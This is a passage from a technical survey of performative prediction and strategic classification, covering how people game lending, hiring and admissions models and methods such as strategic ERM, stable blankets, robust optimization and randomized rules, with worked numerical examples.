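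In their experiments, advice aimed at real improvement remained valid in every setting, including some that the theorems don't cover. Two common methods that aim only to change the prediction did much worse. In a model of college admissions fitted to real data, the acceptance rate of people who followed advice from these methods fell by nearly 80% after the refit. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so this figure shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often it fails.

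### Telling the model's effect from outside drift

A lender that sees its data change needs to know whether its model caused the change. If applicants cluster just above the cut-off and the cluster moves when the cut-off does, that suggests the model is the cause, because a recession would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A staggered deployment, in which randomly chosen branches get a new rule first, gives stronger evidence. If average balances rise by $2,600 in those branches and by $600 in the others, the new rule probably caused about $2,000 of the increase. The comparison is less reliable if applicants can choose their branch or learn about the rule elsewhere.

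A trial in one area also gives some information about a wider release, but people elsewhere may respond differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' response makes the model's forecasts come true, while the wider population's response makes them wrong. The paper's guarantees use the share of test drivers who changed their route, and these guarantees weaken as people respond more strongly.

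To find out whether predictions change outcomes, an institution can assign some predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each case a positive or negative prediction by the toss of a coin and comparing the outcomes. For a bank, this would mean offering good or bad loan terms at random. If α₀ and α₁ are the repayment rates in the two groups, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

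N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

For repayment rates of 70% and 90%, N is about 31. For 70% and 75% it is about 613, and for 70% and 71% about 16,000. At these sample sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the bank would need about twice as many cases. The simple test can also miss effects that go in opposite directions for different kinds of people. And it can't detect gaming before the prediction, because applicants are then responding to the rule, not to their own result. To measure that, the bank has to vary the rule or what people know about it, as the researchers did in the Kenyan experiment.

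*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a model's predictions change who arrives over time. The test divides the range of a feature into groups, assigns one prediction to each group, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If favourable predictions attract more people, each group should grow while its prediction is favourable. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow the timing of the swaps.

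In simulations, this test could usually separate the two kinds of drift, unless sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. Standard drift detectors can't make this distinction. One that looked only for rising errors missed the model's effect entirely, because the feedback in these simulations made prediction easier. But the new test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no such effect, although its nominal threshold was 1%. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. It works best before the ordinary model has brought the population to a stable state, because after that little change is left to detect.

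Both tests require the institution to give some people predictions it has reason to think are wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that randomized testing may be unethical in some settings. A bank might accept the cost of a few hundred random loan offers, but a hospital could not assign treatments at random if it had good reason to think one was better for the patient.

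## Can the response be predicted before deployment?

An institution that knows how much people value a favourable prediction, and how much money or effort they need to change each feature, can calculate their response before deploying a model. If it knows less, it has to deploy models to learn how people respond, sometimes more models than any real institution could try. Every method relies on some assumption about how people behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the resulting model can be less accurate than one trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM).

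### When costs and gains are known

ERM tests each candidate model on the features in the old records. *Strategic ERM* first moves each person in the records to wherever they would go in response to the candidate, and then tests the candidate there. Levanon and Rosenfeld minimize, apart from an optional penalty,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f; Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where Δ_f(x) is the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The classifier f appears twice because it both makes the predictions and determines where people move. The outcome yᵢ stays as recorded, so the method assumes that every change is gaming. Using only the old records of the hundred loan applicants, the method would give 20 errors at a cut-off of 50 and none at 70.

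A linear rule allows a shortcut. Suppose the lender accepts applicants with w·x + b ≥ 0, and the cost of a change depends only on its Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Let B be the longest move that acceptance is worth. An applicant with a negative score is at a distance of −(w·x + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The cheapest way to be accepted is to go straight to the boundary, and applicants do so if the distance is at most B. The lender therefore ends up accepting everyone whose original features satisfy

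w·x + b ≥ −B‖w‖.

The response effectively moves the boundary by B towards the rejected applicants. The lender can cancel this by subtracting B‖w‖ from b, which moves the boundary back by B. For example, if the weights are 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5, so with B = 2 the lender raises the required score from 20 to 30. An applicant with features of 0 and 5 scores 20, and can reach 30 by moving a distance of 2, to 1.2 and 6.6. If applicants can't change some of the features, ‖w‖ includes only the weights of the features they can change.

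This shortcut fails if B differs between people, and the lender then has to search for the best rule numerically. Training algorithms usually do this by following a gradient, but the best response to a classifier has no useful gradient. A small change in the weights can make a person give up on acceptance and jump back to their original features. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the classifier's jump from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve:

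σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1).

z is the score, and a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. The first term curves upward, so the person's best move is hard to find. The algorithm replaces this term with its tangent at the current guess, solves the easier problem, and repeats both steps from that solution, usually no more than five times. At the final solution, a further small move would bring no gain. This condition determines how the solution shifts when the weights change slightly, which gives the gradient used in training.

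Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested what happens when the assumed response is wrong. In one simulation, people could move only along a curve, but the strategic model assumed they could move freely. The strategic model classified 52% of them correctly, compared with 89% for a model that ignored the response. When the researchers estimated the curve from the data and included it, accuracy rose to 98%.

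### Non-linear classifiers

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method requires the score to be linear in the features that people can change, but the score can depend on the other features in any way. They used the method with a neural network that predicted bankruptcy from a firm's history, and assumed that firms could change only their latest figures.

Geary and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 by restating the person's problem, which had been to maximize gain minus cost. Their algorithm looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the person accepted, provided that the cost is less than 2, the value of acceptance. It adds a penalty for violating each condition and raises that penalty for as long as the violation continues. Finally, it checks both conditions and returns the person to their original features if either is not met.

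A simulation that overlooks worthwhile moves can make a model look safer than it is. For one type of neural network, an older gradient method found such moves for 27% of people, while the new algorithm found them for 80%. The network's accuracy was over 63% in the first simulation but 50% in the second. Training against the new algorithm helped only a little, raising an ordinary network's accuracy after people responded from 50.0% to 54.3%, while its accuracy on unmodified records fell from 73.6% to 62.5%. The new algorithm can also miss an easier route to acceptance, so exact best responses might reduce accuracy more than these figures show.

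### Why the predicted response can make rules too strict

If a lender assumes that everyone responds perfectly, it will set its cut-off high enough to stop the best-informed defaulters. In the earlier example, where some applicants misjudged the cut-off, this assumption led to a cut-off of 70, although 65 would have caused fewer errors. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the rule that is optimal when people are perfectly rational and informed imposes the largest *social burden*, which is the effort or money that people with good outcomes must spend to be accepted.

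A strict rule can impose this burden even when its predictions are perfect. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an example in which every qualified person must spend almost as much as acceptance is worth to be accepted. They suggest adding the social burden to the training objective as a penalty. In simulations with credit card data, a mild penalty lowered the burden and reduced accuracy little or not at all.

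### When changing a feature also changes the outcome

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's causal algorithm predicts how both features and outcomes will change when people respond to the model. Its user has to know how hard it is for people to change their features, and has to divide those features into causes of the outcome and proxies for it.

The algorithm fits an outcome model h to the old records. To test a classifier, it predicts each person's new features, then evaluates h at the new values of the causes and the old values of the proxies. It uses the old proxies because they contain information about hidden causes, which don't change when someone games a proxy. In the earlier car insurance example, the fitted model was C + P/2, where C was a cause of safe driving and P was a proxy, such as owning a minivan, for careful habits. Suppose a driver starts with zero for both and raises C to 1 and P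 to 2. The algorithm predicts an outcome of 1, which is right on average. Using the new value of P as well would have given 2.

This step assumes that the proxy reflects only hidden causes. In the hiring example, contributions to open-source projects were an effect of skill, so their old value partly reflected the applicant's old level of training. The fitted model was (C + P)/2, so the same step would predict that one more unit of training adds 0.5 to skill, when it actually adds 1.

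People who don't move keep their recorded outcomes. To make the switch smooth enough for training, the algorithm uses

new outcome = y + m · (h(new causes, old proxies) − y),

where m is close to 1 for people who are predicted to move and close to 0 for everyone else. It then looks for the classifier with the lowest loss on the predicted features and outcomes.

After deployment, the institution gets records from people who have changed their proxies, which show how outcomes change at proxy values the old data didn't cover. But these records contain only the new proxies, and fitting h requires the old ones. The algorithm therefore finds all the old proxies each person could have had and averages them, weighting each by how common it was in the original population. It uses this average in place of the missing proxies, refits h to the old and new records together, and trains the next classifier.

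The algorithm can also explore by favouring classifiers that lead people to areas of the data with few records. In one artificial example, the algorithm did no better than chance without exploration but made no errors with it. On the card fraud data described earlier, exploration raised the final accuracy from 86.6% to 87.8%. Exploring with real applicants, though, would mean encouraging them to make changes whose effects nobody knows yet.

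Wrong assumptions about outcomes can be hard to notice in advance. On the spam data, strategic ERM's assumptions implied an accuracy of 91.2%, but it achieved 84.0%. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested their own algorithm with some causes labelled as proxies and some proxies labelled as causes. Its accuracy fell slowly as they mislabelled more features, and even with every label wrong it was no lower than that of strategic ERM. Leaving the mislabelled features out reduced accuracy more than mislabelling them did.

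### When the costs are unknown

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) consider institutions that must choose one classifier and keep it, as is common in public policy. They prove that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in the estimated cost can leave a classifier with trivial accuracy in the worst case.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants score 50 and repay, and the other half score 49.9 and default. If everyone can raise their score by 20 points, a cut-off of 70 separates the two groups perfectly. But if they can actually raise it by 20.5 points, the lender accepts everyone, and if they can raise it by only 19.5, it accepts no one. Either way, half of its decisions are wrong. Accuracy falls this sharply only because so many applicants have nearly the same score. Among the hundred applicants with evenly spread scores, a one-point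 mistake about how far they can raise their scores adds only one percentage point to the error.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of plausible costs. If the lender with the hundred applicants knows only that their reach is between 10 and 30 points, it should choose a cut-off of 70, which misjudges at most 10% of them. If it assumed a reach of 10, it would choose 60 and might misjudge 20%. The algorithm for finding such classifiers uses only old data. Halving the remaining gap to the best worst-case risk takes about four times as many computation steps, but no extra deployments.

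When there are several features, the weights determine how much an error in the estimated costs matters. If changing each feature has a fixed cost per unit, a person can raise their score by at most their budget times the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. A mistake about the budget therefore does more harm when this ratio is high. The ratio is an example of a *dual norm* of the weights, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show the value of penalizing it.

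In a simulation by Levanon and Rosenfeld, the true costs were a quarter of the estimate. A model that relied on the estimate was right in 74% of cases, and one trained for the worst case over a range of costs was right in 91%. But the range has to include the true costs, and a wider range makes the model more cautious.

If an institution can change its classifier often, it can instead learn from the responses it sees. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study a setting in which people arrive one at a time and the institution sees only their changed features. It doesn't know their original features or what they want, and both can vary from person to person. For a broad family of costs, the institution's average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier. Miller and colleagues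 note that the analysis assumes people are rational and have particular utilities and costs, which makes the institution's risk convex. If people behave differently, the risk may have several low points, and the method could settle at one that isn't the lowest.

Another option is to learn how people choose without explaining why. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) assumes that each person compares only a few options. A college applicant, for example, might choose between three levels of preparation for a language test. Only three numbers from the college's model then matter to that applicant, the chances of admission at each level, even if the model has thousands of parameters. The college can fit a second model of how applicants choose between such options, using each applicant as an observation. This works less well if people can change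 many features in many ways, because the number of options then grows quickly.

### Estimating the population's response

An institution with no model of individual behaviour can still estimate the distribution map D(θ) by deploying several models and observing the population that each one produces.

*Performative gradient descent*, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, introduced, adds the effect of the changing population to each update. Suppose the website that forecasts attendance at a festival has tried forecasts of 10 and 12, in hundreds of people. Average attendance was 15 and then 16, and the standard deviation was 6 and then 7, so each unit of the forecast adds 0.5 to both. At a forecast of 12, the gradient of the expected squared error has three parts:

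- The direct effect of raising the forecast is 2 × (12 − 16) = −8 per unit.
- The effect through average attendance is 2 × (16 − 12) × 0.5 = 4.
- The effect through the standard deviation is 2 × 7 × 0.5 = 7.

Retraining accounts for only the first part and raises the forecast. The parts sum to +3, so the website should lower its forecast. Repeated updates lead to the optimal forecast of 9.

The method requires the institution to know the general form of the distribution, for example that it is normal with an unknown average. If the website wrongly assumed that its forecast affected only the average, it would calculate −8 + 4 = −4, raise the forecast, and end up at 20, the same forecast as under retraining. The institution also needs at least p earlier deployments to estimate how the population responds to each of a model's p parameters.

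*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption about the whole distribution with one about how a model shifts it. This also makes the estimated gradient less noisy. In the paper's example with normally distributed data, the variance of the older estimate is at least 42 times as large with ten variables, and over 2,600 times as large with a hundred. Subtracting a suitable constant from the loss reduces these ratios to 6 and 51 at best. *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) compares both methods on a simulated shop that sets prices for 100 products. Only the newer method found the optimal prices.

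These methods also assume that people respond fully before the next update. In the earlier example of slow adaptation, comparing consecutive rounds would miss more than half of the long-run effect of a higher forecast. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, adapted their method to populations that change gradually.

### Fitting a model of the response first

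Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, the institution deploys randomly chosen models and uses regression to estimate how the data shift with the model's parameters. It also collects data under a model with all parameters set to zero. In the second stage, it uses these estimates to calculate every candidate model's performative risk and picks the model with the lowest risk, without further deployments.

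Suppose the bank from the first example finds an average balance of $4,800 when the weight on the balance is 0.02, and $6,400 when the weight is 0.06. Raising the weight by 0.04 added 1.6 thousand dollars, so k = 1.6/0.04 = 40. The bank can then predict balances under any weight θ by adding 40θ thousand dollars to the original balances.

This calculation assumes that everyone's data shift by the same amount, and the method can fail badly if they don't. In the example of the employer and the test, gaming ability varied around an average of zero. The average score was the same under every weight, so the regression would find no response. The employer would keep the ERM weight, which does much worse after people respond than the weight that plain retraining reaches.

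The second stage is easiest when the performative risk is convex, because any low point is then the lowest. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge, and a condition called *mixture dominance* holds. Roughly, this condition requires that the population that arises under an average of two models be no harder to predict than a mixture of the two models' own populations. If the model only shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters, the performative risk can be convex even when people respond strongly.

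Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, extend the two-stage approach to other models of the response and calculate the cost of choosing a wrong one. The final model's risk exceeds the lowest possible performative risk by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all candidates, between a candidate's true performative risk and the risk that the best-fitting response model predicts. More data can't reduce this error, but the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

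A model of how people respond to forecasts can be useful even if it is wrong. In an example adapted from earlier research, an institution forecasts an event whose true probability is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ² when the forecast is θ. The institution omits the squared term and assumes the probability is 0.5 + bθ. With enough data from random forecasts, it estimates b = 0.275 and chooses a forecast of 0.81, which has an expected squared loss of 0.205. Retraining would settle at a forecast of 0.68, with a loss of 0.216, while the lowest possible loss is 0.200, at a forecast of 1.

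For cut-offs, Lin and Zrnic estimate people's reach from the share who end up at the boundary. This estimate can be too low if some people don't know the exact cut-off. In the worked example, when all hundred applicants knew the cut-off of 50, 21 of them ended up there, which implies a reach of 20 points. If only a third knew it exactly, about 7 would end up there, and the lender would infer a reach of about 6 points. The lender would then choose a cut-off of 56, which misjudges 9.7% of applicants, compared with 6.7% at the best cut-off.

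### Searching without a response model

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, assume only that similar models lead to similar populations. Their method builds on *bandit* algorithms, which learn by trying options and seeing how well each one does. An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn only the deployed model's risk, but an institution that deploys a model also gets data on which it can test every other model.

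If the population moves by at most ε per unit of change in the parameters, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, then

|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose Lε is 0.5 and the deployed model has a risk of 0.20. Another model, 0.1 away in parameter space, has a risk of 0.30 on the same data. Its performative risk must be between 0.25 and 0.35, so the institution can rule it out without deploying it. The method doesn't require convexity, but it does require an upper bound on Lε. The method may discard the best model if the bound is too low, and will rule out very few models if it is too high.

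The main obstacle is the number of deployments needed. Ignoring constants, and with Lε = 1, getting within 0.1 of the lowest risk takes about 10^(d+2) deployments, where d measures how many dimensions the search has to cover and can be as high as the number of parameters. That is 1,000 deployments for d = 1 and a trillion for d = 10.

| Method | What the owner must know or assume | Deployments needed |
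|---|---|---|
| Strategic ERM | Costs and gains | None before the final model |
| Causal algorithm | Also which features are causes | None before the first model; later rounds improve it |
| Worst case over costs | A set that contains the true costs | None before the final model |
| Performative gradient descent | The form of the distribution | At least one per parameter, then one per update |
| Two-stage method | That the data shift linearly | Roughly 100 records under random models, for ten parameters and an error of 0.1 |
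| Derivative-free search | That the performative risk is convex | Roughly 10,000 records under varied models, for the same case |
| Bandit method | A limit on how fast the population changes | Up to about a trillion, for the same case |

The figures in the last three rows leave out constants, so they show only how differently the methods scale. In Miller and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation with a weak response, the two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while derivative-free search had not finished after a million.

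Even a few deployments may be too many if the models are random. Miller and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a lender that did the same would count savings against applicants about half of the time. The lender could instead deploy small variations on its current model, but it would then need more records to detect the applicants' response.

ICLR Blogposts notes that institutions often prefer plain retraining because it doesn't require a model of how people respond, and argues that deploying different models on different groups only to collect data would be highly unethical. It suggests focusing on cases where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features, as when a bank's forecast determines a borrower's interest rate, which affects whether the borrower repays. The bank already has records of the rates it charged and who repaid, so it can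 often study that response without deploying a new model.

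## Which models hold up when the response is unknown?

An institution that cannot predict how people will respond can still choose features that are hard to game. The simplest choice is to use only direct causes of the outcome.

### Models that use only direct causes

People can change a model's forecast only by changing the features it uses. If each feature is a direct cause of the outcome, changing it also changes the outcome, so Kühne and colleagues conclude that nobody can game such a model. However, restricting a model to direct causes makes it less accurate on the original population. In the hiring example, leaving out contributions doubles the error on that population from 0.5 to 1, and the company loses this accuracy whether or not applicants would have responded.

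The protection fails if the institution measures the cause poorly, as when a bank can't tell savings from borrowed money. Covariate shift can still reduce accuracy if the model has the wrong shape, as in the earlier example of practice and performance, or if people move to feature values where outcomes are harder to predict.

Dropping a feature can reduce a model's accuracy more for some people than for others, as American credit scores show. The scores count credit cards that an applicant may use as an authorized user without being liable for the charges. Some companies charge $1,000 to $2,000 to add a customer, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept account. Brevoort and co-authors, cited by Kühne and colleagues, estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that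 its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse, FICO reduced their weight instead. Brevoort and co-authors found that leaving these accounts out makes no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but significantly reduces accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

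Causal features may also reduce the need for retraining. *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) shows that a model might need no further changes after deployment if its features form a *Markov blanket* of the outcome, which contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A second version of the abstract names only the direct causes. The difference matters because the Markov blanket in the hiring example includes contributions, and the company needed a new intercept once applicants had gamed them. The result for the Markov blanket must therefore depend on which features people change in response to the model.

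Even a model based on direct causes lasts through retraining only if the company keeps excluding the other features. While the company ignores contributions, nobody has a reason to game them, so they predict skill well in the new data. Refitting the model with contributions included would bring back the original rule.

### The stable blanket

Direct causes are often a smaller set than safety requires. In the game that Kühne and colleagues study, the institution knows which features people can change, but it may not know what they want. It looks for an *invariant set*, a set of features given which the outcome's distribution is the same whatever people do to the features they can change. If there are no unmeasured confounders, the direct causes form such a set. The *stable blanket* is another, and it contains:

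- the direct causes of the outcome;
- its direct effects, except those that people can alter and those that lie downstream of an effect people can alter;
- the other direct causes of the effects that remain.

Suppose the company in the hiring example also gets a rating from each applicant's former manager:

R = Y + L + e₃.

Y is skill and L is the manager's leniency, which the company knows from the manager's other ratings. L and e₃ have variance 1 and are independent of everything else. The stable blanket includes the rating because applicants can't alter it. It also includes leniency because leniency is another cause of the rating. Leniency alone doesn't help predict skill, but the company can subtract it from the rating. Contributions are excluded because applicants can alter them.

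| Features in the model | Error if nobody responds | Error if everyone adds s to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 |
| Training and rating | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Training, rating and leniency (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All of these and contributions | 0.33 | 0.33 + s²/9 |

The stable blanket has half the error of the model based on training alone, and gaming doesn't affect either. The model with all the features has an even lower error, but only while s is below about 1.2.

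Kühne and colleagues prove that a model based on the stable blanket is never less accurate than one based on direct causes, for two kinds of responder. They first consider any fixed response. The stable blanket contains all the information in the features about the outcome, except what comes from the alterable effects and anything downstream of them. It includes the direct causes, so using the rest of it as well cannot make the model less accurate. This holds under every response, including the most harmful one, so the result follows for a responder who wants the model to be as wrong as possible.

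The second kind of responder wants a higher (or lower) forecast and subtracts from that benefit a penalty that doesn't depend on the model. Under any response, each model's average forecast equals the average outcome, because the relation that the model uses hasn't changed. A given response therefore brings the same average benefit under both models. People choose the same response to both, and under that response the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the other model.

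The order can reverse when people have other goals. In one of the paper's examples, a person can switch on a feature, which lowers the probability of the outcome from 1/2 to 1/3 and also makes a second feature reveal the outcome exactly. The person wants the average squared forecast to be low, so high forecasts count more than proportionally. If the model uses only the direct cause, the person switches the feature on, and the expected squared loss is 0.22. If the model uses the stable blanket, the forecast would equal 1 in a third of cases with the feature on, so the person leaves it off, and the loss is 0.25.

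### When the stable blanket discards too much

A stricter test is to compare the stable blanket with every possible model, including those that use alterable effects, and to judge each by its loss under the worst response. Kühne and colleagues prove that no model has a lower worst-case loss than the stable blanket if one condition holds. For every possible response, there must be another that leaves the stable blanket's features distributed as before, but in which the discarded features add no information about the outcome. A model that relies on the discarded features gains nothing from them under this second response, so its worst loss can't be lower than the stable blanket's.

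This condition fails if people can make only small changes. If all applicants added the same amount, at most 1, to their contributions, the model with all the features would have an error of at most 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the stable blanket.

It can also fail when people have complete control over a feature. Suppose half of all applicants are reliable, and each applicant picks one of two referees, perhaps depending on how reliable they are. The first referee always reports the truth and the second is wrong 10% of the time. The choice of referee is an effect that applicants can alter, and the report lies downstream of it, so the stable blanket excludes both. With no features left, the company forecasts 50% for everyone and has an expected squared loss of 0.25. If it instead believed the first referee and forecast 90% after a good report from the second and 10% after a bad one, its expected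 loss would be at most 0.09, whichever referees the applicants chose. This works because applicants can choose who reports on them but can't make the report useless. The example adds a story to Kühne and colleagues' counterexample.

Planning for the worst response can also be too cautious when people aren't trying to maximize the model's error. In another of the paper's examples, a model that uses a feature people can change has a worst-case error of 1.33, compared with 1 for the stable blanket. But the people in the example want low forecasts, and the response they would choose gives the first model an error of only 0.67.

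### Simulations and the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also tested the two safer models in the simulations mentioned earlier, where people could shift two of five features. The outcome had two direct causes, one effect that people couldn't alter, one that they could, and a fifth feature downstream of the alterable effect. If nobody responds, the equations of the linear version imply an error of about 0.016 for the model with all five features, 0.083 for the stable blanket and 0.16 for the direct causes. The errors of the stable blanket and the direct causes stay the same however people respond. The five-feature model becomes less accurate than the stable blanket once everyone shifts the alterable effect by about 0.45 in the same direction, which is only a seventh of that feature's standard deviation.

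In the non-linear version, the stable blanket again predicted better than the direct causes at every strength of response. Its error rose somewhat as people became able to respond more strongly. About 80% of this increase arose because the response pushed outcomes to values where the unalterable effect was less informative about the outcome, and the rest was fitting error.

The researchers ran a test on physical data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source, polarizing filters and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded 12,500, using the colour settings and the readings at the other two positions. An automated responder could alter the readings at the third position by switching on an infrared lamp and turning a filter, by amounts that depended on the outcome. It chose the setting that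 gave the lowest average forecast.

Each of the 49 candidate environments had its own lamp and filter settings. In the reported results, the responder could choose among at most the 24 closest to a reference setting, so it never had access to the strongest reversals of the pattern in the training data. It could still substantially lower the forecasts of the model that used all the features. When the responder had many settings to choose from, that model also had the highest error of all the models.

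The experiment also showed that a wrong causal graph can raise a model's error. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The tunnel's documentation suggested a graph in which the stable blanket contained only the colour settings. That graph implied that sensor readings would be unrelated once the colours were known, but tests on the training data mostly rejected this. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If there is one, the readings at the second position also belong to the stable blanket. The model based on the first graph was still robust, but its error was higher than it needed to be. A different mistake in the graph could have led the researchers to include a feature that the responder could alter, and the model would then not have been robust.

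They also tried a method that doesn't need a graph. It compares data from several training environments, finds the sets of features whose relation to the outcome appears the same in all of them, and averages the models based on the most predictive of these sets. From three environments with 10,000 observations each, it selected exactly the colour settings and the readings at the second position. Once the responder had at least five settings to choose from, no other model had a lower error. But the method needs environments that differ in relevant ways, and a relation that stayed the same in all the old data may still change when people respond.

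### Allowing for errors in the estimated response

An institution that has an estimate of the distribution map may prefer to use it cautiously. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, judge each model by the worst loss over all populations close to the predicted one. If D̂(θ) is the estimated distribution for model θ, they minimise

max Risk(θ, Q), over all Q with KL(Q ‖ D̂(θ)) ≤ r.

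KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of each case's probability under Q divided by its probability under D̂(θ). It is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the true distribution lies within radius r of D̂(θ), the model's true performative risk can't exceed this worst-case value.

Suppose one model has a predicted loss of 0.20 for every applicant. Another has a loss of 0.1 for 90% of applicants and 0.9 for the other 10%, so its average loss is 0.18. With r = 0.044, the share of badly predicted applicants could rise from 10% to 20%, which would raise the second model's average loss to 0.26. The robust method chooses the first model because its loss would stay at 0.20.

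To find the worst case, the institution doesn't have to search through distributions one by one. Xue and Sun show that it equals the minimum, over positive numbers μ, of

μ log E[exp(ℓ/μ)] + μr, with the expectation taken under D̂(θ).

The exponential gives extra weight to large losses, especially when μ is small. The algorithm alternates between finding the best model for the current μ and the best μ for the current model.

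The radius determines how cautious the method is, and they propose two ways to choose it. If the institution can list some plausible distribution maps, it takes the smallest radius that includes all of them, measuring their distance from the estimated map at the model it would deploy with that radius. If it has a small sample from the population it cares about, it can fit a model for each of several radii and keep the one that does best on that sample.

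In a credit-scoring simulation, Xue and Sun assumed a response strength of ε = 0.5, although the true value could be higher or lower. The wider the range of possible values, the more the robust method could reduce the worst-case risk. In a second simulation, the lender knew how people would change two features and assumed the other seven were fixed. The robust method helped when people could change those seven features moderately or substantially, but the ordinary method was better when the seven really were fixed.

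The method has limits when decisions depend on a cut-off. If the institution only counts errors, the method never changes the ranking of models, because the model with the lowest predicted error rate also has the lowest worst-case rate. The neighbourhood also leaves out anything that the estimated map treats as impossible. A lender that expects the hundred loan applicants to raise their scores by at most 20 points predicts no errors at a cut-off of 70. If they can add 30 points, ten defaulters will reach 70, but no radius includes this outcome, because the estimated map has no defaulters at that score. The earlier method of planning for a range of costs would cover it. Neighbourhoods based on the earth mover's distance could also allow for such moves, but Xue and Sun leave them to future work.

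The guarantees from Rodemann and colleagues require only that people's response changes continuously with the model, so users of the model don't need to estimate that response. In their example with German employment records, a job centre weakens its guarantee when it sends more people to training because a model predicts they will be unemployed for a long time.

### Choosing between rules at random

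An institution can also make gaming less worthwhile by leaving people unsure which rule they will face. In Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the institution publishes several classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one for each person after that person has responded. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because a random rule can give one classifier a probability of 1.

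Suppose an employer has time to test applicants on only one of two topics. Qualified applicants know both topics. Unqualified applicants know neither, but they can cram for a topic with effort equal to 60% of the job's value to them. If the employer announces the topic in advance, all the unqualified applicants cram for it and pass. If the employer picks the topic by coin toss on the day, cramming for one topic gives them only a 50% chance of getting the job, which isn't worth the effort. Cramming for both guarantees the job but takes effort equal to 120% of its value. So nobody crams, and the employer makes no errors.

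Geary and Gouk prove that randomizing is strictly better than using a fixed rule if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules with no best response in common. They argue that the second condition is plausible when features reveal overlapping information, because different rules can then rely on different features. They also show that fitting a randomized rule takes about as much data as fitting a fixed one.

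The odds matter too. If cramming costs only 0.4 per topic, a fair coin screens out no unqualified applicants, because they do best by cramming for both topics. With odds of 65 to 35, they do best by cramming only for the likelier topic, and 35% of them fail. Geary and Gouk's proof uses equal odds and assumes that any response other than the best one does a rule less harm. Cramming for both topics breaks that assumption, so an institution needs to know something about the costs before it can rely on equal odds.

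An institution may also find it hard to keep to a random rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that in many natural cases with a single feature, an institution using a random rule that beats the best deterministic one has a reason to switch to another rule once people have responded. They suggest that the institution commit itself by arranging to see only a noisy version of the feature. They also note that the law in some places requires college admissions to follow a deterministic rule. Another drawback of random rules is that two applicants with identical records can get different results.

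### Who pays for a robust rule

Instead of changing the features, a lender can raise its cut-off, but this increases the social burden on qualified people. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define that burden as

B(f) = E[lowest cost of reaching an accepted position | y = 1].

Suppose each extra point takes the same effort for the hundred loan applicants. The table shows the lender's errors after people respond and the average number of points the 50 who repay would have to add.

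| Cut-off | Applicants misjudged | Average points needed by people who repay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 10 | 9.3 |

Raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 removes ten errors and adds 1.1 points to the burden. Raising it from 60 to 70 removes ten more errors but adds 3.1 points. Above 70, both the lender and the applicants are worse off.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when people are only gaming and looking like a better risk always takes more money or effort. Any rule that is more accurate after the response than the best rule for the old data also imposes a higher burden. This is a reason to prefer some stable models to the optimal one. For example, the cut-off of 60, where retraining stopped, imposes about a quarter of the burden of a cut-off of 70.

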